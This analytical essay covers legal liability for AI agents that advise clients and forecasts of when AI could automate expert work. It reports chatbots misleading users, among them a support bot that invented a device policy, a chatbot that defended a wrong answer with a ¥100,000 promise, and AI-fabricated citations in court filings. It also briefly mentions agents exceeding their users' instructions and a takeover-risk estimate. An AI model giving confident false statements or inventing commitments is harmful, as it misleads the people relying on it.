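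In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had misled a customer. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable and that doing so caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site and that customers didn't have to check one part of it against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

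The decision has had more influence than its legal status suggests. A small-claims tribunal made it, and the academic lawyer Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and rather superficially analysed. Air Canada did not submit the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal never decided whether a good disclaimer would have protected the airline. Still, Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that an English court would take a similar approach. It also says nobody yet knows how much oversight of a chatbot counts as reasonable, or who is responsible when another company supplied the AI.

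### Later rulings

A German court ruled in June 2026 that the AI summaries above Google's search results were Google's own statements. According to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026), the summaries had accused two Munich publishers of running scams. Google argued that users could check the linked sources, but the court rejected that defense.

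Developers of general chatbots have done better in court. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* describes a user in China who asked a chatbot about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. The chatbot's replies defended the answer and included a promise to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim. It held that a provider must warn users clearly and take reasonable measures to improve accuracy, but doesn't have to guarantee correct answers. In 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia also rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT could make errors.

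These rulings come from different legal systems, but their outcomes are compatible. Air Canada was describing its own fares, which it could easily have checked, and Google was publishing accusations on its own results page. The developer of a general chatbot, however, can't check every answer in advance. On this reasoning, an accounting firm that offers its clients a tax agent is in much the same position as Air Canada, while someone who asks a general chatbot about tax will find it harder to get compensation.

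Several pending cases test that last point. A Danish tenant, Klaus Elmfelt, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in November 2026. According to Proto Thema's *ChatGPT*, he claims that ChatGPT told him he could withhold rent without risking eviction, and that he became homeless as a result. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* reports a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, who died after allegedly reducing her epilepsy medication on ChatGPT's guidance. OpenAI replied that the case involved an older version. No court has ruled on either claim. Some cases will end without a ruling. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that Character.AI and Google settled two suits over teenagers' deaths without admitting liability.

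From 9 December 2026, a revised European directive will make some claims easier by treating software as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. If courts accept that wrong advice is a defect in the software, a patient harmed by an agent may therefore have a much better claim than a client who overpays her tax because of one.

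When individual losses are small, liability gives firms little reason to check their agents' advice. Suppose an agent answers 100,000 customers a year and misleads 1 per cent of them, who lose £500 each. The total harm is £500,000, but if only one victim in 50 claims, the firm pays £10,000. Checking every answer at £1 each would cost £100,000. Society would gain overall if checking prevented more than a fifth of the harm, but the firm would lose money by doing it.

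### Can an agent bind its principal to a contract?

A company is bound by what its human representatives agree to if it gave them authority or led the other side to believe it had. Software isn't a legal person and can't be a representative in this sense, so the law usually treats what it does as the act of whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, provides that two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

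A program's mistake doesn't necessarily cancel the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to accept a price about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what that side's programmer knew when he wrote the program. This test is hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer decided what it would say.

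The Hangzhou court held that the chatbot's promise of ¥100,000 didn't bind its provider, because it didn't express the provider's intention. That seems right for a general chatbot, since no sensible user would think the company had authorised such a bet. An agent with a job title is different, because an employee who gets permission from "Daniel in HR" has good reason to rely on it. The National Law Review describes agents that write from a company address with a corporate signature, and discusses whether one could bind the employer to a period of leave.

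PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a support bot named Sam at Cursor, which makes programming software. In April 2025 Sam told a customer that each subscription covered only one device, and Cursor had to explain that it had no such policy. Cursor could easily withdraw the invented policy because it restricted the customer's rights. If Sam had offered a free year instead, Cursor would have found it harder to refuse. Passing an agent off as staff carries a legal risk even where it is allowed, because it strengthens the customer's argument that the agent had authority.

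### What a licence does

Licensed professionals must prove their competence, and they also owe duties to their clients. A doctor must take reasonable care, and a lawyer must also keep the client's secrets and put the client's interests ahead of her own. A professional body can bar anyone who breaks the rules from practising, which ends their career in that profession.

The duty of loyalty is hard to apply to AI agents, because an agent's developer can have interests of its own, such as a commission on the funds the agent recommends. One model could also advise both spouses in a divorce, which a law firm couldn't do. Separate conversations would keep each spouse's secrets from the other, but any mistake the model made about the law would affect the advice to both.

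Barring an agent from practice could be more powerful than barring a person, since withdrawing a model stops every copy at once. That also makes a ban harder to use, because it could leave millions of people without advice overnight, whereas striking off one doctor inconveniences only her patients. The developer could also get around the ban by releasing a slightly different model the next week.

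Finance avoids some of these problems by licensing firms as well as people. American robo-advisers, which use software to choose investments, register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and owe clients the same duties as other investment advisers. The regulator can therefore inspect and fine the company, whichever model it uses. This looks like the easiest approach to extend to AI agents, although it depends on inspectors being able to tell good advice from bad.

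An AI without a licence may also break laws that reserve certain work for professionals. Mondaq's *Generative AI Not Immune From Potential Legal Action* describes a lawsuit that an insurer filed in Chicago after its opponent used ChatGPT to try to reopen a settled claim. The insurer says it spent $300,000 on its defence and that ChatGPT was practising law without a licence. The court will have to consider whether ChatGPT acted as a lawyer or only helped the user do without one, as a textbook might.

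### A ban in Illinois and a trial in Utah

In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists there may use AI for paperwork, but not to talk to clients in their place or make treatment decisions, and each violation can cost $10,000. Other states have narrower rules. Tennessee, for example, bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

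Utah instead lets companies apply for temporary relief from its rules so that it can test their products. In January 2026 it began a trial with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for common long-term conditions without a doctor's approval. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the trial excludes some drugs, including addictive ones. Before the trial, the company itself reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases, but urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription.

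The 250 checks would catch a common error but could miss a rare one. If doctors find no serious mistake among them, the true rate could still be about 1.2 per cent, or 1,200 in every 100,000 renewals. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, they would need to check about 3,000 renewals without finding a serious mistake.

Utah's approach is better at producing evidence than Illinois's ban, which leaves nobody to study. Illinois can reasonably answer that a person in a mental health crisis shouldn't be the one to discover an agent's faults. But its law probably doesn't stop people from confiding in a general chatbot not sold as a therapist, so some of the risk remains unsupervised. The EU's rules for testing high-risk systems fall between the two. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a trial can last up to six months,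 with one extension of the same length. Participants must normally consent, the system's decisions must be reversible, and the provider is liable for any damage.

### When professionals pass on unchecked work

Deloitte's Australian firm charged the government about A$440,000 for a review of a computer system that penalises welfare claimants. After the report came out in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic in Sydney, noticed that it cited research papers that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model and refunded the last instalment of its fee.

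The government department said that the recommendations hadn't changed, but readers can't tell whether a recommendation rests on evidence if some of the evidence is fictional. The department had also accepted and published the report without noticing the errors, and an outsider who knew the literature found them. In the EU, AI-written text published to inform the public on such a subject now needs a label, unless someone has reviewed its substance and takes editorial responsibility. The Commission doesn't count a spelling check as a review.

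Invented citations in court have become routine. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI had made up. It listed about 712 cases in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 1,545 on 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). The database grew by about five cases a day in both intervals, so the rate was roughly steady during 2026.

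The true number of filings with invented citations is certainly higher, since the database includes only those that a court noticed and wrote about. The database also includes filings by people who represented themselves. Stanford CIS examined 114 cases that involved lawyers and found that most came from solo practices or small firms. Lawyers there may have fewer colleagues to check their work, though big firms may also be better at correcting mistakes before a judge sees them.

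Courts can punish a lawyer for filing a model's errors, though they can't punish the model. Some judges have made lawyers pay costs, and Charlotin lists a British case in which a lawyer was referred to their professional body over one invented citation and four misrepresented ones. New court rules quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Five new cases a day suggest that punishment hasn't solved the problem, even though looking up a citation takes minutes. Lawyers are unlikely to be more careful with errors that take hours to find.

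### Insurance, audits and records

The National Law Review advises employers to make the employee who deploys an agent responsible for what it produces. This lets the firm name a person for each piece of work, but it is unfair to an employee who has no time to check the work. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely control.

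Insurance can pay victims even if no one in the firm is found personally at fault. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London began offering policies, through the startup Armilla, that cover businesses sued over an underperforming AI product. Other insurers are more cautious, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to their general liability policies.

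Agents' work is hard to insure partly because agents on the same model make the same mistakes. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a £100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about 100 claims a year, or £10 million, and rarely much more. If all the firms use one model that has a 1 per cent chance a year of failing everywhere, the average is still £10 million a year, but the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe £1 billion at once. It would have to charge for holding that much capital, or limit how many of its customers use the same model.

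An insurer also pays only if someone brings a claim, and a claim requires a record of what the agent did. American brokers must already keep their business messages for at least three years, and PYMNTS reports that their regulator, FINRA, has told them to develop procedures for agents that exceed their users' instructions. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act will require companies to keep those systems' logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a crash, but too short for a pension recommendation that turns out badly after ten years.

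Audits can detect problems before anyone is hurt, but the company being audited usually pays the auditor. Independent auditors chosen by an insurer would have a better incentive, since the insurer loses money if they miss something. Neither insurance nor audits create a duty of loyalty. An agent could pass every accuracy audit and still steer clients towards its developer's products, unless the auditor also checks for that.

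### Do the rules protect clients or professionals?

Critics argue that licensing protects the income of people who already have a licence, and they have some evidence. A White House review in 2015 found that licensing raises prices and that most research doesn't show an improvement in quality. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that Americans on low incomes got no help or not enough help with 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. Without an AI adviser, most of them would have nobody to advise them.

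But bad advice can leave people worse off than no advice, and people with little money are the least able to afford a mistake. If Elmfelt's account is true, he would have been better off asking nobody and paying his rent. Sellers of cheap services can also promise more than they deliver. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", but American regulators found that it had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

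Much of the disagreement is about how often the advice does harm. Suppose 100 tenants each have a valid claim worth £1,000. Ten can afford a lawyer. Of the other 90, a fifth would win without help, and half would win with an AI adviser. Allowing the adviser would bring those 90 tenants an extra £27,000. If it also led 5 per cent of them into a mistake costing £2,000 each, they would lose £9,000 but still be £18,000 better off as a group. They would be worse off as a group only if more than 15 per cent made such a mistake.

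The break-even point is much lower when a mistake can't be undone. If bad advice made a tenant lose her home, a loss equivalent to £50,000, the adviser would do more harm than good once it misled more than 0.6 per cent of users. This favours strict rules for evictions, medicines and psychiatric crises, and light ones for letters about deposits. Professional bodies tend to set rules by type of work instead, so a lawyer's monopoly may cover both the eviction and the letter.

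## When do forecasters expect this, and how good are their grounds?

The boldest forecasters see a substantial chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027, while a panel of experts surveyed in spring 2026 put a similar milestone around 2050. The early dates depend heavily on a study of one company, and most of the study's evidence isn't public. Both groups are mainly predicting what the best AI will be able to do, which is only one of the conditions for a large workforce of trusted agents.

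### Six different milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts three milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the other two. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

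Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, forecasts superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. The website Metaculus collects forecasts of when the first general AI system will appear. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

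| Milestone | Forecast | When made | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (one forecaster's median) | April 2026 | All work except programming |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 | All work except AI research |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | Cost, checking, trust, responsibility |
| Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | November 2026 | The same |
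| First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 | Whether anyone runs many copies |
| Better than most professionals in every occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Cost, checking, trust, responsibility |

Some of these milestones are also harder than the question requires. An accounting firm could use thousands of agents to prepare tax returns long before any AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every occupation. Conversely, an AI could do excellent AI research without being licensed or insured to advise a patient.

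Forecasts of the number of agents are rare. The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) summarises Christiano's view that there could soon be billions of agents better than the best people at almost everything. The memory estimate in the section on costs allows for far fewer agents on frontier models through 2027.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

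METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, strengthened the case for early dates. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved on an index that combines many tests. It found, in results quoted by thezvi, that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in the research. Anthropic's staff said they used AI mostly as an assistant rather than letting it work alone.

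The figure of 1.9 is less certain than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR would not be surprised if the true value were 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives two of METR's reasons for thinking the figure may be too high: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

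Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly in informal polls and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's. A METR (2026) survey published in May also gives reason for caution, because respondents said AI tools had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times.

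Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a sensible reason, but without the evidence readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR takes no money from AI companies and now requires recusal in such cases.

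Mother Jones reports that in its November report, OpenAI used a metric similar to METR's and found only a small increase in the rate at which its models improve. So there is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-defined tasks, weaker evidence that AI is the main cause, and little evidence yet that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

### From a faster pace to a date

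If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. That number surprised Lifland and colleagues, who base their new forecast largely on it. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030, according to thezvi, and is now 2027.

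They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in "research taste" (the ability to choose promising experiments), late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, and mid-2028 by extending staff members' reports of how much AI helps them. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulations in which AI had already sped up progress by 1.7 times.

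The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on the same company's data or on people's estimates of their own productivity. The February date also comes from histories to which the model had assigned a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues discuss several possible explanations for the model's error but reach no firm conclusion.

METR's figure could be too high, or the model could be wrong. Suppose someone starts with a 4 per cent chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7. If METR's finding is five times as likely when the speed-up is that large as when it isn't, the chance should rise to about 17 per cent. If it is twenty times as likely, the chance should be about 45 per cent. A reader who can't see the redacted evidence has trouble choosing between five and twenty. The forecasters also had other reasons to update, and a starting chance of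 4 per cent may have been too low.

The date depends heavily on how much progress speeds up. Four years of progress at the old pace would take 3.1 years at 1.3 times that pace, 2.1 years at 1.9 times and 1.3 years at 3 times, even without further acceleration.

Christiano's forecast has changed less than the headlines suggest. On 9 September, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that fully automating AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano cited METR's finding and hundreds of mathematical results AI had produced in about a month. The mathematical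 results are impressive, but they are weaker evidence about work that is harder to check than mathematics.

Other forecasters who take the possibility seriously are less confident. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

All these early dates depend on nobody deliberately slowing down, so a forecaster could be right about the technology and still get the date wrong. A slowdown may happen, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary one. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call.

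### The slower forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year for it is 2050, while the institute's superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047. Because the experts also see a one-in-five chance that it won't happen this century, the year by which they give it even odds is later than 2050.

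The definition explains part of the gap, because a single occupation that resists automation would delay the date. Timing also explains some of it, because neither group had seen METR's assessment, so their dates don't reject it. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, and the Metaculus date of October 2032 comes from a late-July copy of the site. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert underestimates progress.

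More recent evidence for a slower timeline comes from actual work, such as the short real-task horizons that Naam calculated from OpenAI's data. But Naam acknowledges that he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released figures of similar quality. So the two sides are partly describing different companies as well as different kinds of task. Anthropic's agents could be much better at real work than OpenAI's figures suggest, or their gains on tests could shrink just as much in real work as OpenAI's do.

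Progress could also slow for lack of resources. Mother Jones notes that recent gains came with huge increases in spending and computing power, and those increases may not continue. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The word "may" makes his prediction hard to prove wrong. Agents did join the workforce in a loose sense, since firms such as McKinsey were soon counting them in the thousands. But they mostly didn't change what companies produced, and that October the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was only 2.5 per cent.

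AI 2027 made more precise predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 per cent. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The figures behind the average vary widely. A critic quoted at Second Thoughts objects that it mostly reflects benchmarks and data centre construction, while the speed-up that AI gave programmers had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level. The reply is that AI companies' revenue, then at 80 per cent of the prediction, has since risen above it. Revenue is the better sign that customers find AI useful, but the programmers' speed-up matters more for whether AI will soon improve itself. Using METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues now estimate that the speed-up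 of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario, so either the speed-up grew sharply within a year or one of the measurements is poor.

The group's dates have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines in August, and the large change followed in November. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but moves of several years within twelve months suggest that the uncertainty is wider than any one edition conveys.

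More cautious forecasters may also have been wrong. thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is a few months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this as a testable forecast and concludes that it is unlikely to come true.

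### Adoption has its own timetable

How soon large numbers of agents work for ordinary firms depends on how fast firms adopt AI, as well as on what AI can do. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports US Census data in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. The share would reach 50 per cent in nearly five more years if it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, or in a little over three if adoption followed the S-shaped curve common for new technologies. The survey counts any use of AI, including at a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot.

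Large firms are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Perhaps profits lag because firms are still paying to reorganise their work, or because they haven't used the time agents save to cut costs or raise revenue.

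Economists have found little overall effect on jobs so far. A survey of executives (National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 34836) found almost no net change in employment. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Both results can be true, because firms can hire fewer juniors without much effect on total employment. Employment is also slow to reflect what agents can do, since a firm may use agents to produce more with the same staff.

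Revenue growth suggests faster progress. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from faster-growing companies making up more of the total. For example, if one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 10 and grows 10-fold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company's growth has sped up.

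Revenue also doesn't measure how many firms use agents seriously, because a few heavy users can account for much of the spending. In a November interview, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

A very capable agent could speed up adoption, because it would need less help from the firm that uses it. But it wouldn't automatically remove the need for insurance, legal responsibility or a client's trust. For advice in particular, putting these in place may take longer than developing the technology.

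### Combining the conditions

Suppose a forecast needs five conditions to hold by 2030, and each has an 80 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

or about 33 per cent. If they always hold or fail together, the chance is 80 per cent. It could even be zero if exactly one of the five always fails, because five separate 20 per cent chances of failure add up to 100 per cent. The individual probabilities therefore settle very little without some idea of how the conditions are connected.

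Many of the conditions probably share causes. Suppose there is an even chance that AI improves quickly, and that each condition has a 95 per cent chance of holding if it does and 65 per cent if it doesn't. Each condition's chance still averages 80 per cent. The chance that all five hold is the average of 0.95^5 and 0.65^5, or about 44 per cent.

The safe way to multiply is to estimate each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. For two conditions,

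P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A forecaster might give a 50 per cent chance that firms will be able to check agents' work cheaply. But if agents can already do whole jobs, they will probably be better reviewers too, and the chance might rise to 70 per cent. Forecasters who multiply their initial estimates for each condition miss this link and end up too pessimistic.

Long lists of conditions create the same problem. The first section lists seven conditions. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of meeting all seven would be 21 per cent. Splitting "trust" into three smaller conditions at 80 per cent each would lower that result, even though nothing in the world had changed. A list can also include conditions that have substitutes. For example, a universal agent credential matters less if clients buy advice from a firm they already know that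 takes responsibility for its agents.

Large populations of AI agents can't work as knowledge workers and advisers until every necessary condition is met, and the chance of that is no higher than the chance of the least likely condition. Treating a forecast of capability as a forecast of the whole outcome is therefore the opposite mistake. If capable agents and workable insurance each have an even chance of arriving by 2030, and the two are independent, the chance of having both by then is 25 per cent.

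### What would change each side's mind?

Those who expect rapid change in 2027 should become less confident if Anthropic's next few models return to the rate of improvement seen before October 2025. A speed-up of only 1.1 in a similar study at another leading company would also be strong evidence against their view. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of its pace of progress. If it finds that the speed-up came mainly from something other than AI, that would weaken the case for a feedback loop.

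Real work offers the best test of forecasts of slow change. If the 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's real tasks doubled every four months, it would pass two hours by October 2027, and it would be hard to argue that gains on tests don't carry over to ordinary projects. A clear rise in the share of firms reporting higher profits from AI would also be evidence against slow change, as would insurers covering agents that advise clients without human review.

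If no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2027, that will be weaker evidence against the forecasters who expected one than many people will probably claim. thezvi, in *AI #194*, points out that even a well-calibrated forecaster sees events arrive after the median date half the time. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of arrival by then and another gives 10 per cent, and someone trusts both equally. If it doesn't arrive, the first had given that outcome 40 per cent and the second 90 per cent, so that person should now put about 69 per cent on the second forecaster being right. If it does arrive, they should put about 86 per cent on the first.
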